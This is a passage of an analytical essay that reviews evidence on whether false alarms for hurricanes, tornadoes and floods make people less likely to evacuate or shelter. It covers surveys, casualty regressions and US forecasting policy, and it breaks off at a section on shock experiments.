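If half of a town has been through an unnecessary evacuation and half of the town leaves for the next storm, a correlation of −0.06 means that 47% of people with that experience leave, compared with 53% of those without it. The average correlation is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But four of the five studies found a negative relationship, and the interval includes a gap of 15 points. Five studies is also below the minimum of six that Huang had set for drawing meaningful conclusions.

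The later published version, *Who Leaves and Who Stays* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016), covered 38 studies of real evacuations and 11 of hypothetical ones. *Factors that influence an individual's decision to evacuate before a hurricane* (Mensour, 2024), a summary for Evidence Aid, put the finding more firmly. It reported that unnecessary evacuations had no influence on later decisions and that this should allay concerns about false alarms. "No large effect" would be a safer reading of the 2014 numbers.

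Correlations of this kind are also skewed because only people who evacuate can evacuate unnecessarily, and people who evacuate once tend to do it again. In Baker's South Carolina sample, 89% of those who had left for Bertha also left for Fran, against 29% of those who had stayed. These figures show that some households are more cautious than others, not that false alarms encourage evacuation. The same pattern pushes the pooled correlation upwards, so a real cry-wolf effect could be larger than −0.06 suggests. A fair test compares people who left for a storm that missed with people who left for one that hit, as the comparison between the two Carolinas does.

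Phone-location data could in principle track whole communities from storm to storm without relying on people's memories. *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations* (Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues, 2024) combined monthly movement records from 2018 to 2023 for eight coastal states, from Texas to North Carolina, with data on more than 400 evacuation orders. It estimated that people would give up nearly twice as much to get away from a hurricane under a mandatory order as under a voluntary order or none. Voluntary orders had no detectable effect in any demographic group. The study didn't examine whether an area's earlier false alarms made a difference, but its results suggest that one obvious remedy for false alarms, issuing a milder order when the forecast is doubtful, would prompt very few people to leave.

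### When a lucky escape makes people careless

Experiments by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin suggest a different way a miss could reduce evacuation. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), they gave volunteers written scenarios about a hurricane threat. Some volunteers also read that they had come through similar situations unharmed because they were lucky. Those volunteers were less likely to choose flood insurance in one experiment and evacuation in another. The effect persisted when the experimenters varied the stated probability of damage.

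The next year, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, the same three researchers studied how people interpret near misses. Volunteers who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the next danger and took more risks. When the description emphasized that a disaster had almost happened, people took more precautions instead. The researchers found the same pattern in scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

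A storm that leaves a house dry can thus persuade its owner that the house is safe, or that the family was lucky if a tree came down across the drive. Neither reaction has much to do with trust in the forecaster. An owner may fully believe the next forecast and still stay, so this mechanism differs from the cry-wolf effect. It fits the 1996 interviews, in which people who planned to stay mostly said their homes were safe and rarely complained about officials. If near-miss complacency is the real problem, issuing fewer warnings won't help much, but telling people how close the last storm came might.

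How much of this carries over to real storms is uncertain. Volunteers who choose to evacuate on paper don't have to spend money or leave home, and the National Research Council's warning about hypothetical answers applies here too. Differences between the groups' answers are still more informative than the answers themselves, because both groups face the same artificial question. Real residents also have far more to go on than one sentence about the past, including the storm's size, their neighbours' behaviour and the governor's order. That may be why the effect shows up clearly in experiments but is so hard to find on the Carolina coast.

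### Irene and Sandy

The best-known case for the cry-wolf effect comes from New York. In August 2011 the city ordered evacuations before Hurricane Irene, which Mayor Michael Bloomberg called "a matter of life and death." The Dresch family of Staten Island obeyed. Irene was milder than they had expected, and burglars robbed the empty house. When Hurricane Sandy approached in October 2012, the family stayed. Sandy knocked the house off its foundation, and George Dresch, 55, and Angela Dresch, 13, died. A New York World story, which MintPress News republished, compared the family's experience with the research available that November.

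Shelter use can change a great deal while evacuation stays the same, because most evacuees go to friends, relatives or hotels. About 9,600 people went to New York City's shelters for Irene and 6,100 for Sandy, a fall of more than a third that seemed to fit the cry-wolf effect. But 375,000 people lived in the mandatory evacuation zone, so even the higher number was under 3% of them. During the two Elena evacuations in 1985, the number of people in shelters in Jackson County, Mississippi, rose from 2,500 to 12,000, although officials believed that roughly the same number had left home each time.

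Surveys of hundreds of residents of New York, New Jersey and other areas, taken before each storm, gave the theory less support. Robert Meyer of the Wharton School, one of the researchers, said that routine preparations, such as buying extra food and water, were "exactly the same" for both storms. The team had not finished analysing evacuation when the story appeared. This is an important gap, because someone whose trust had fallen a little could sensibly keep buying water, which is cheap, but stop evacuating.

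The Dresch family's story isn't a clean example either, because they learned from Irene both that forecasts can exaggerate and that leaving home can get you burgled. Under the cost-loss rule, the burglary gave them more to lose by leaving, which would have made them more reluctant to go even if they trusted the forecast as much as before. Plenty of Staten Islanders had also stayed for Irene, and firefighters had to rescue more than 60 people in the borough from floodwater. Those who stayed for Irene can't have been reacting to its false alarm. Other researchers in the story pointed to local pride in toughing things out, and to residents whose homes had never flooded.

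Still, the reassuring surveys come mostly from the south-eastern coast, where people see hurricanes often, and New York may be different. As the story pointed out about Baker's work in Panama City, Florida, one false alarm among many accurate forecasts may matter little. Irene, however, had brought New York its first major hurricane warnings in more than two decades, so most New Yorkers had only that storm by which to judge the next warning.

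## Do people ignore tornado and flood warnings that are often wrong?

Households have only minutes to act on a tornado warning and may have little more in a flash flood, so they have to rely more on whoever issued the warning than they do with a hurricane. In much of the United States and Japan, tornado or flood warnings are also frequent enough for residents to form an opinion of them, which New Yorkers could hardly do with hurricane warnings. Several research teams have asked residents of such places how often they think warnings are false, and what they did, or would do, when one came. The results conflict, partly because residents' opinions of the warnings have little to do with the official record.

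### How often people think warnings are wrong

Trainor and colleagues completed 804 phone interviews in 17 places between 2008 and 2010, each within a month of a local tornado or tornado warning. They asked people to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area, from 1 (never) to 10 (very frequent). Almost two-thirds answered 1 or 2, although most areas had an official false alarm ratio above 50%. After adjustment for age, past experience and other differences between people, a county's false alarm ratio did not predict its residents' ratings, but people with more trust in their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer.

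Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, also found a wide gap between perceived and official false alarm ratios (FARs), using four online surveys of about 4,100 adults in twelve southeastern states. Participants put the frequency of false alarms at 39 out of 100 on average, while the official FAR of their counties over the previous five years averaged about 87%. Roughly 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in that period had been false. The correlation between perceived and official FAR was 0.01. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) surveyed 640 Nebraska undergraduates, whose average perceived FAR was 45%. For floods, Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, and likewise found no significant relationship between a municipality's FAR and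 the ratio its residents perceived.

The 39 isn't strictly an estimate of the FAR, because participants rated how frequent false alarms were on a scale from "never" to "certainly". Someone who gets one warning a year, always false, could reasonably answer 10. Participants also rated the accuracy of their tornado alerts at about 64 out of 100 on average, close to the 61 that a FAR of 39% would imply. But people who gave high ratings for false alarms were no more likely to give low ratings for accuracy, so many of them can't have treated the two as opposites.

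Even an attentive resident would struggle to learn the official FAR. The counties in the southeastern surveys had about 12 or 13 tornado warnings each in five years. To tell a FAR of 85% from one of 95%, a resident would have to notice and remember whether one or two of those warnings had been right.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found a closer connection. They matched a large regional survey against the Weather Service's archives of warnings and tornadoes, and concluded that people's impressions of accuracy depend partly on what had happened where they lived, as well as on their knowledge and demographic characteristics. Local records therefore seem to influence opinion somewhat, but not enough for the other surveys to detect.

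### What people call a false alarm

Trainor and colleagues also asked, "Could you please describe what a false alarm is?" Three coders sorted the answers.

| Description of a false alarm | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen | 41.1% |
| A warning without good reason | 35.2% |
| Don't know, or no meaningful answer | 8.5% |
| A test or malfunction of the warning system | 6.8% |
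| Something that didn't happen, with no further detail | 6.1% |
| No such thing as a false alarm | 2.3% |

Many of the answers assigned or excused blame, although the question didn't ask about it. People in the largest group accepted that forecasters aren't perfect and that storms change course. The second group included people who thought a storm spotter had made an honest mistake, but also one who said "they lied to us and they don't know what they're talking about." People who think the forecaster lied have much better reason to stop listening than people who think the storm weakened at the last minute.

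The interviewers asked what "false alarm" means, not what people thought of their own warnings, so the answers don't show that a third of the public feels deceived. Neither of the two main definitions predicted whether people took protective action. The definitions may be related to how common people think false alarms are, but the paper's results conflict. In the simple correlations, people who described an unjustified warning rated false alarms as slightly more frequent. The regression table has the opposite sign, which Trainor and colleagues found difficult to interpret. A labelling error could explain it, because the other yes-or-no rows in that table give figures for people without a trait (no children, no family plan), and this row may do so too.

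In Kyushu, Watanabe and colleagues showed people a diagram of a river at six stages, from rising water to flooding inside their own home, and asked when they would count a flood warning as a hit. People tended to say the river had to reach a hazardous level, overflow or break a levee. Few required damage to their own home, so residents would count many close calls as hits. Perceived and official ratios were still unrelated after the researchers accounted for each person's definition.

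The boundaries of a warning area also affect what looks like a false alarm. *VigiFlood* (2020), a paper about a game on flood alerts in France, points out that each alert covers a whole department, an area with many towns and river valleys. When one valley floods, most of the department can stay dry, and people there can be convinced that the alert was wrong. Even a truly false alert may be a reason to be more vigilant, because the heavy rain that prompted it can leave the soil saturated and the rivers high, making the next storm more likely to cause a flood.

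### Do places with more false alarms respond less?

Trainor and colleagues found that they do. Their result is about odds, which are the number of people who act divided by the number who don't. For each extra percentage point of county FAR, the coefficient was −0.020 for taking any protective action and −0.049 for sheltering as opposed to doing nothing. To convert a coefficient into a change in odds, multiply it by the change in FAR and raise e to that power. For ten more points of FAR this gives

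e^(−0.020 × 10) = 0.82 for any action, and e^(−0.049 × 10) = 0.61 for sheltering.

When a county's false alarm ratio (FAR) is ten percentage points higher, the odds of acting are about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing are about 39% lower. If 70% of people in one county took some action, the model would predict about 66% in a similar county with the higher FAR. Among people who either sheltered or did nothing, if 70% sheltered in the first county, it would predict about 59% in the second.

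Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between FAR and protective behaviour, and they urged significant caution in interpreting it. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach completed an interview, partly because they called each number at most four times to finish while memories were fresh. Two-thirds of respondents were women and 31% were over 65, compared with 51% and 13% of residents in the places surveyed. But an unrepresentative sample alone doesn't create a difference between counties, so I worry more about two other features of the design.

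One problem is that everyone in a county shares the same FAR, so the 804 interviews supply at most 17 different values of it. The regressions treat the interviews as 804 independent pieces of evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Differences between the storms could also explain some of the link between false alarms and inaction, even if people lost no trust in warnings. Two of the 17 events were pure false alarms, and others included tornadoes rated EF4, the second-highest grade of strength. The analysis didn't adjust for this, and each county's FAR was an average over three years that included the year of the event. A warning followed by a violent tornado lowers the county's FAR, and it also gives people a strong reason to shelter, since they may be able to see or hear the tornado coming.

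In Lim and colleagues' much larger southeastern sample, neither a county's FAR nor the number of tornado warnings it had received predicted whether people had acted. Their margins of error allow for a fall of up to about 6% in the odds of acting for every ten additional points of FAR. Trainor and colleagues estimated an 18% fall, with a margin of about 6% to 29%, so the two results are barely compatible. However, the southeastern surveys asked a looser question. People counted as having acted if they remembered any physical response to a tornado watch or warning, including collecting supplies, and the tornado could have been years earlier. Such answers could miss a tendency not to take shelter.

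Even if Trainor and colleagues' larger estimate is right, it doesn't justify the stricter approach that US forecasters adopted around 2012. The national FAR has fallen by about five points since the 2000s, which would raise the odds of sheltering by about 28%. If half of the people who got a warning used to shelter, 56% would now. But the share of tornadoes with a warning in advance fell from 70% to 50% between 2011 and 2016. The chance that a typical household gets an advance warning of a tornado and obeys it would therefore have dropped from 35% to 28%.

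### Do people who expect false alarms respond less?

In the surveys, perceived false alarm ratio (FAR) does not predict behaviour better than the official figure, even though households can only react to the false alarms they notice. Trainor and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's ratings of false alarm frequency and what they did. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper on flood preparedness, reports that Jauernic and Van Den Broeke found a student's odds of sheltering at first fell by nearly 1% for each extra point of perceived FAR. Lim and colleagues found instead that the odds of acting rose by 0.8% for each point. Ten more points of perceived FAR thus go with odds that are about 9% lower among Nebraska students and 8% higher in the Southeast.

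Lim and colleagues called their result counterintuitive and suggested that scientists and the public may have different things in mind when they talk about false alarms. Several explanations are possible:

- Acting may teach people about false alarms. Somebody who has carried two children to the basement remembers that no tornado came, while a neighbour who ignored the siren may have forgotten it by morning.
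- The question was about frequency, so people in the stormiest parts of a county may give high ratings for false alarms because they get many warnings of every kind. They may also be readier to shelter. Lim and colleagues adjusted for the number of warnings per county, but warnings vary within a county.
- Some people choose high numbers and agreeable answers whatever the question. This would also explain why those who rated their alerts as very *accurate* were more likely to say they had acted.
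- False alarms may really make people better prepared, by giving them practice.

Only the last of these would mean that false alarms do some good, and the surveys can't separate it from the others. The result is better evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect in the Southeast than for a benefit from false alarms.

Two Japanese flood studies also disagree. Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, surveyed 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture, near Tokyo, about a heavy rain warning during Tropical Storm Yun-yeung in 2023. They used propensity scores to compare people who had thought before the storm that false alarms were common with people who hadn't, but whose characteristics suggested they were equally likely to think so. Believing false alarms were common had no significant effect on any type of protective action. A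 causal forest, which looks for subgroups with unusually large or small effects, found no substantial differences in the effect between people.

With only 419 respondents, though, the survey could easily miss a real difference of up to about ten percentage points between the two groups, assuming they were equal in size and about half of each took a given action. Watanabe and colleagues had more than twice as many respondents, and found that people in Kyushu who perceived more false alarms were significantly less likely to evacuate. Evacuating is also more demanding than most precautions against heavy rain, so a modest loss of trust might stop people from evacuating but not from checking the forecast or moving the car.

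In a survey by Ripberger and colleagues, people who thought the warning system made more errors, including false alarms and missed events, trusted the Weather Service less. People with less trust were less likely to choose protective action in response to a hypothetical warning. An office that issues fewer warnings to protect its reputation will miss more tornadoes, and may lose as much trust through those misses as it gains by avoiding false alarms.

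### What people say when asked directly

Researchers have also asked people whether false alarms put them off. *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms* (Barnes, 2006) reported a mail survey of 419 people who lived in or beside the floodplains of Denver, Colorado. Of these, 78% said they would prefer more flash-flood warnings even if that meant more false alarms or close calls, and only 23% said that one or two of these would make them less confident in later warnings. Women and older people were the most tolerant. Among respondents aged 76 and above, 93% wanted more warnings, compared with 67% of those aged 18 to 35.

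This evidence that officials should reconsider the conventional view is weaker than Barnes thought, because only 16.5% of the people who received the survey replied, and those who did were probably more interested in flood warnings than their neighbours. The question also covered only "one or two" false alarms. A careful Bayesian would lose little trust after one false alarm, so most of the Denver respondents gave a sensible answer, but they might answer differently about the tenth false alarm in a row.

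The paper also describes earlier interviews in which emergency managers said that false alarms hadn't reduced their own confidence but that they expected them to reduce the public's. If most people think this way, officials could keep believing in the cry-wolf effect even where it is weak.

Participants in the southeastern surveys responded to six statements about how a false alarm would affect them. Of these participants, 57.9% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 49.5% that they would be more likely to prepare. But 44.3% said they would be more critical of future warnings, 38.3% would second-guess them, and 55% would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Many people must have agreed with both the encouraging and the discouraging statements.

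The 55% may matter most because, when a tornado is minutes away, someone who checks two websites and looks outside before sheltering may respond too late. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke also found that students commonly confirmed the danger before sheltering. Lim and colleagues cite research by Paul, Stimers and Caldas on the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, which found that residents used to frequent false alarms did not respond promptly. A survey that measures only whether people acted would miss this kind of cry-wolf effect, which would show up as delay.

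People who hadn't acted in a past tornado gave similar reasons to the coastal residents who stayed at home in 1996. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 1,341 said they didn't believe the storm was a threat, and 868 said a previous experience had suggested they weren't in danger. Only 459 said they didn't believe the alert was accurate. After escaping harm before, more people seem to have concluded that they were safe than that the forecaster was unreliable.

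In a French survey reported in *VigiFlood*, 17.65% of respondents said they were less vigilant after what they saw as a false alert, and another 14.71% said they were never vigilant anyway. Those percentages are consistent with a sample of 34 people or a multiple of 34, and many respondents had recently lived through serious floods in October 2018.

### Relief, anger and the practice swing

False alarms seem to cause little anger. Lim and colleagues asked participants how often they felt each of 17 emotions during a tornado warning and after one that proved false. On a five-point scale, relief was 1.63 points higher and gratitude 1.38 points higher after a false alarm than during a warning, while fear, unease and anxiety were all more than a point lower. Anger, contempt and disgust did not change. Watanabe and colleagues similarly found that people in Kyushu felt more pleased and at ease,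 and less sad and angry, after a false flood warning.

People naturally feel better once a tornado has failed to arrive, but these figures don't show how they would feel about a fifth false alarm in one season. Reactions also depend on the kind of false alarm. Nautilus described what happened in Carnation, Washington, a town 16 miles below a 200-foot dam. A crew working on the warning system accidentally set off the siren that tells residents the dam is failing, and it sounded for more than 40 minutes. One woman thought she was going to die. Seven more false alarms followed over four years, leaving residents with lingering stress and anxiety. Because there had never been any danger, they couldn't blame the alarms on a storm or feel grateful that it had missed them.

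In Kyushu, perceiving many false alarms reduced evacuation, but the reduction was smaller among people who reacted to them with positive emotions. Watanabe and colleagues therefore propose that officials replace the usual Japanese term for a false alarm, *karaburi* (a swing and miss in baseball), with *suburi* (a practice swing), so that residents come to see an unnecessary evacuation as a drill rather than a failure. They also recommend that forecasters explain why they issued a warning, why they had to do it early and how uncertain it was.

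The proposal is inexpensive and sounds reasonable, but nobody in the study heard the new term, so the study doesn't show that renaming would change behaviour. Trust in the Japan Meteorological Agency may explain both the positive feelings and the evacuations. People who trusted the agency felt more positive after false alarms, and they were probably also more willing to leave home when it issued a warning. If so, a more positive name would do little for residents who distrust the agency. A false alarm is also practice only for people who acted on it.

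### Why the surveys disagree

| Survey | People | Measure of false alarms | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 in 17 US places | County FAR; rating from 1 to 10 | Recalled action, within a month | Less action where county FAR was higher; rating made no difference |
| Lim and colleagues | About 4,100 in the US Southeast | County FAR; rating from 0 to 100 | Recalled action in a past tornado | County FAR made no difference; more action with a higher rating |
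| Ripberger and colleagues | Large regional US survey | Perceived errors, compared with official records | Stated response to a hypothetical warning | Less trust and weaker response with more perceived errors |
| Jauernic and Van Den Broeke | 640 Nebraska students | Perceived FAR | Sheltering at first | Less sheltering with higher perceived FAR |
| Barnes | 419 in Denver floodplains | One or two imagined false alarms | Stated confidence | 77% expected no loss of confidence |
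| Matsuda and colleagues | 419 in Chiba, Japan | High or low perceived FAR | Action during one storm | No significant effect |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 997 in Kyushu, Japan | Municipal FAR; perceived FAR | Evacuation | Less evacuation with higher perceived FAR |

Much of the disagreement comes from using "false alarms" to mean both the official record and people's impressions of it. A forecaster can lower the official FAR by issuing fewer warnings, but people's impressions barely change with it. So although the Nebraska and Kyushu surveys both found a negative effect of *perceived* false alarms, they give little reason to think that fewer actual false alarms would lead more people to shelter or evacuate. Ripberger and colleagues come closest to linking the official record to people's impressions, and those impressions to trust and response, but they measured response with a hypothetical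 warning.

Distrust can also produce this pattern without false alarms. People who dislike government agencies, or who lost trust in a local television forecaster years ago, may say that most warnings are false and also ignore them. The survey would then show a link between perceived FAR and inaction, although the distrust came first. Trainor and colleagues considered this possibility, and it fits well with their finding that trust predicted people's ratings when the official record didn't. Matsuda and colleagues tried to address the problem by using propensity scores to compare similar people, and found no effect. But propensity scores can adjust only for measured characteristics, and the sample was small.

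Memory also adds error. Trainor and colleagues kept the delay before interviews short, but most interviews followed a real tornado, when people had just seen a warning come true. They suspected this might have lowered the ratings of false alarms. If nearly everyone gives a rating of 1 or 2, the ratings can hardly predict who sheltered. The southeastern surveys allowed much longer delays, and people may remember themselves as more careful than they were.

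Stated intentions can exaggerate the cry-wolf effect in one survey and hide it in another. A person who has just told an interviewer that they trust the Weather Service may feel obliged to say they would obey its next warning, which would make the link between trust and response look stronger than it is. In Denver the bias probably hid the effect, because few people like to say that one mistake would make them ignore a flood warning.

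People in Trainor and colleagues' high-FAR counties sheltered less, even though they didn't believe that their warnings were often false. They may have picked up the habit of staying put from neighbours and local television, without forming an opinion about accuracy. Or the counties may have had weaker storms in the weeks before the interviews. Telling these explanations apart would take data from many more than 17 places, and records of deaths and injuries cover thousands of tornadoes.

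## Do more people die where warnings are more often false?

Casualty records cover thousands of tornadoes, not 17, and don't depend on people's memories. But researchers who use them have to infer whether people took shelter, and weaker houses or more distant hospitals can also raise the death toll.

### Twenty thousand tornadoes

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter ran regressions on more than 20,000 US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the typical gap between one place's ratio and the average. The pattern held whichever area and period they used to calculate the ratio.

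Sutter and Simmons (2010), in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, set out the method in more detail. For each tornado, they took the warnings that forecasters had issued in the same state over the previous twelve months and calculated the share that were false. Using only earlier warnings avoids a flaw in the survey by Trainor and colleagues, whose county figures included the year of the storm itself. The regression covers 20,605 tornadoes and adjusts for:

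- the tornado's damage rating (from F0 to F5), path length, time of day, month and year, and whether it struck at a weekend;
- the share of mobile homes in the counties it crossed, and their population density, income, poverty, education, race, age, sex and commuting times;
- how many minutes of warning people had.

In this kind of model, each factor multiplies the expected number of deaths. The coefficient for FAR is 0.784 and one standard deviation is 11.7 percentage points, so the multiplier is

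e^(0.784 × 0.117) = 1.10.

That means 10% more deaths and 9% more injuries. If a set of tornadoes killed 100 people in a state where 70% of warnings were false, the same tornadoes would kill about 110 where 82% were false. The margin of error is about 1% to 19% for deaths and 2% to 15% for injuries. The 10% and 9% estimates are below the ranges in the 2009 paper, and Sutter and Simmons don't explain the difference, so people who cite the research give different percentages for what looks like a single result.

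The estimate for deaths depends on very few storms. Only 347 of the tornadoes killed anyone, and 41 of those accounted for half of all deaths. With so few deadly storms, a regression can produce strange results. In this one, tornadoes with 16 to 20 minutes of warning killed over 50% more people than similar tornadoes with no warning, and that result is more statistically significant than the link between false alarms and deaths. Sutter and Simmons think it is probably an anomaly caused by a few deadly storms. One of the storms with a long warning struck Saragosa, Texas, in 1987. It killed 30 people despite a warning 22 minutes earlier, because residents were watching Spanish-language channels that didn't broadcast it. The injury estimate is more reliable because 1,988 tornadoes injured someone.

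### What else differs between states

The regression adjusts for some of the obvious alternative explanations, including time of day and mobile homes. A tornado between midnight and 6 a.m. kills nearly 2.5 times as many people as a similar one in the early afternoon, and one standard deviation more mobile homes is associated with 36% more deaths. Without the adjustment, either could have created a false link between FAR and deaths if high-FAR states had more night-time tornadoes or more mobile homes.

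It doesn't adjust for the state itself, so any lasting difference between states that its controls miss could look like an effect of false alarms. The Southeast is the main concern, because tornadoes there kill and injure more people than mobile homes and low incomes can explain, and false alarms also seem to be common there. The Birmingham office's FAR was 83% before 2011, and the southeastern counties that Lim and colleagues surveyed averaged about 87%. Local television may also matter. Sutter (2012) found that tornado casualties differ systematically between television markets, and that fatalities are lower where stations invest more in weather coverage. Forecasting practice varies too, and *The Impact of NWS Weather Forecast Office Culture on Tornado Warning Performance* (Smith, 2018) builds an index of office culture to study its influence. An office with good forecasters may also have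 good relations with local emergency managers, and those relations could save lives without any change in public trust.

Comparing each state with itself, in years with more and fewer false alarms, would remove these lasting differences but not the effect of recent disasters. Forecasters issue fewer false alarms on days with many tornadoes, so a state that has just had an outbreak will tend to have a low FAR for the next twelve months. Its residents have also just seen what a tornado can do, and they may shelter out of fear, whatever they think of the forecaster.

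Incomplete tornado records could also create part of the link. If nobody notices a weak tornado in open country, the warning for it counts as a false alarm, and a harmless tornado is missing from the data. A state with poor reporting would then have a higher FAR and more casualties per recorded tornado, even if everyone responded to warnings in the same way. This probably affects injury figures more than death figures, because strong tornadoes cause most deaths and rarely go unnoticed.

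No published study appears to have repeated the regression with storms after 2004. *Lives Saved versus Time Lost* (Ugarov, 2023) uses Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures to estimate what probabilistic warnings would be worth, but doesn't retest the false alarm effect.

### Floods in western Japan

Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025) modelled *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* on the tornado research. They compared 127 municipalities in Okayama, Hiroshima, Ehime and Fukuoka prefectures that had received warnings during the floods of June and July 2018, which caused more than 700 casualties. They excluded deaths and injuries from landslides and adjusted for population, age, sex, the area flooded and the rainfall level that triggers a local warning, which tends to be higher where levees are better.

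Their Bayesian analysis found a 99.7% probability that a higher FAR goes with more deaths. The probability was 99.9% for injuries and higher still for damage to property other than crops. There was no clear relationship between FAR and crop losses, or between missed events and deaths. Municipalities with more missed events probably had *fewer* injuries.

These probabilities look far too confident because of how the FARs were estimated. Japan publishes almost no records of which warnings came true. The exception was a technical report from the Japan Meteorological Agency, which gave the accuracy of its online flood map in each prefecture during the 2018 floods. Kotani and colleagues derived a FAR from each of those figures and assigned it to every municipality in the prefecture. They had to assume that official flood warnings were as accurate as the map's red level, and that accuracy was the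 same before the floods and throughout each prefecture.

The study therefore has 127 municipalities but at most four different FARs, so it is essentially a comparison of four prefectures. Chance alone would put the four adjusted death rates in the same order as the four FARs one time in 24, or about 4%. Any other difference between the prefectures, such as worse flooding or slower evacuation orders in one of them, would also show up as an effect of FAR.

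The assumption about earlier accuracy is also doubtful. Nationally, the FAR of Japanese flood warnings fell from 83% in 2012 to 59% in 2017, and the agency had introduced new warning criteria only a year before the floods. Most of the false alarms residents remembered would have come from the older, less accurate system. The prefectures may have ranked in the same order then, but the study can't show this.

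The odd result for missed events may be the false-alarm comparison in reverse. Forecasters who warn readily have more false alarms and miss fewer events, and Kotani and colleagues tested the two measures in separate models. One deadly flood in a prefecture where forecasters warn readily would therefore make false alarms look harmful and missed events look protective. Kotani and colleagues suggest instead that places with many missed events had suffered damaging floods before, which left residents more alert.

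The property losses also raise a doubt, because evacuating doesn't protect a house. Residents who trust a warning can still put out sandbags or move the car, though. Flood depth could explain both the deaths and the property losses, since deeper water causes more of each and the study adjusted for the area flooded but not for the depth. But deeper water should also ruin more crops, and the study found no clear effect on crop losses. Kotani and colleagues call their assumptions about FAR the most significant limitation, and want monthly records for each municipality so that researchers can follow the same places over time.

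### Do the deaths fit the surveys?

Trainor and colleagues found less sheltering in counties with a high FAR, while Lim and colleagues found no difference. To compare them with the casualty records, we need to know how many lives sheltering saves. Ugarov estimates that taking protective action in a permanent home cuts the risk of death by about 64%, and assumes that 60% of people in a tornado's path take it. On those figures, the death rate as a share of what it would be if nobody acted is

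1 − 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.62.

The share of people who act on warnings would have to fall from 60% to about 50% for deaths to rise by 10%, to 0.68. In practice it would have to fall further, because some people die in tornadoes that strike without warning, and false alarms can't affect those deaths.

Trainor and colleagues' estimates imply a fall of similar size. If a county's FAR were 11.7 points higher, by their estimates the share of people taking any action would fall from 60% to 54%, and the share sheltering from 60% to 46%. The first fall would raise deaths by about 6% and the second by about 15%. The regression's estimate, 10%, is between the two. The largest fall consistent with the southeastern surveys is to about 58%, which would raise deaths by 2%. That increase is within the casualty study's margin of error, though near the bottom.

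This agreement is some evidence that the effect is real, since the phone survey and the death records have different weaknesses. But the two studies aren't fully independent, because Ugarov estimated how well sheltering protects people partly from Simmons and Sutter's estimates of how much warnings reduce injuries. They could also share a confounder, since both compare places with different storms.

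The tornado regression compared states across the whole country, while the southeastern surveys compared counties within one region. If false alarms make people stop sheltering, the link should appear in both. The surveys found no link, which is what we would expect if the national link comes mostly from the difference between the Southeast and everywhere else. But the surveys' loose question about past action could also have hidden a modest effect, so their result favours confounding only slightly. A cry-wolf effect of up to about 10% more deaths per standard deviation of FAR seems plausible, and the upper half of the 2009 range seems too high.

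### What happened when US forecasters cut false alarms

US forecasters have acted as if the effect were large. *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (Christian Science Monitor, 2017) links their stricter approach to warnings after the 2011 tornadoes to concern about false alarms. A National Weather Service survey of survivors in Joplin, Missouri, found that frequent sirens had left many residents complacent. James Spann, a television meteorologist in Birmingham, Alabama, where nearly 80% of warnings had been false, was sure that "a high false alarm ratio in 2011 killed people". Between 2011 and 2015 the national false alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, while the detection rate fell from 75% to 58% and average lead time from 15 minutes to eight.

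Brooks and Correia found that the FAR fell without any gain in forecasting skill. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which forecasters were under no pressure to cut, showed little or no change in 2012. Brooks and Correia's model of the trade-off between false alarms and detection also predicted that, at a FAR of about 75%, lowering the FAR by one percentage point would lower the detection rate by about two points.

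The regression coefficient suggests that a fall of three percentage points in the FAR multiplies expected deaths by e^(−0.784 × 0.03) = 0.98, a reduction of about 2%. Tornadoes killed an average of 59 people a year between 1996 and 2006, so the lower FAR might have saved little more than one life a year.

The harm from missing more tornadoes is probably small too, and smaller than the fall in detection suggests. Most of the tornadoes that forecasters stopped warning about were weak, rated EF0 or EF1 on the Enhanced Fujita scale, and such tornadoes rarely kill. The drop in lead time also looks worse than it was, because the official average counts a tornado without a warning as having a lead time of zero. Among tornadoes with an advance warning, average lead time fell from 18.8 minutes to 15.6, and Sutter and Simmons found no benefit from lead times longer than 15 minutes.

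The change may therefore have raised or lowered deaths by a few a year, and the death toll varies too much from year to year to show which. When the Monitor's story appeared, no season as severe as 2011 had occurred under the new approach. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But the 2009 paper had found that false alarms and lead times affect casualties about equally, so the Weather Service couldn't save lives by trading one for the other.

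Better technology can reduce both missed tornadoes and false alarms. Between 1986 and 1999, new Doppler radars raised the share of tornadoes with a warning from 35% to 60% while the FAR fell from 79% to 76%. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the radars cut expected deaths by 45%. A later version of the analysis put the reduction in casualties at 30% to 45% and attributed perhaps a tenth to a fifth of that reduction to fewer false alarms.

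False alarms also waste time, even if they kill nobody. Until 2007, tornado warnings covered whole counties, and Americans spent about 234 million person-hours a year under them. Sutter and Simmons valued that time at $3 billion, compared with about $520 million for deaths and injuries. The $3 billion overstates what people lost, because it assumes that everyone under a warning stopped what they were doing. Smaller warning areas have since cut the hours by perhaps 70%, and in 2012 forecasters shortened the standard warning from 45 minutes to 30.

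## What happens when false alarms are varied in an experiment?

Experiments avoid the confounding in the casualty records because the researcher decides who gets false alarms and how many. But the volunteers risk only an electric shock, a few pounds or a fictional fine.

### Waiting for an electric shock

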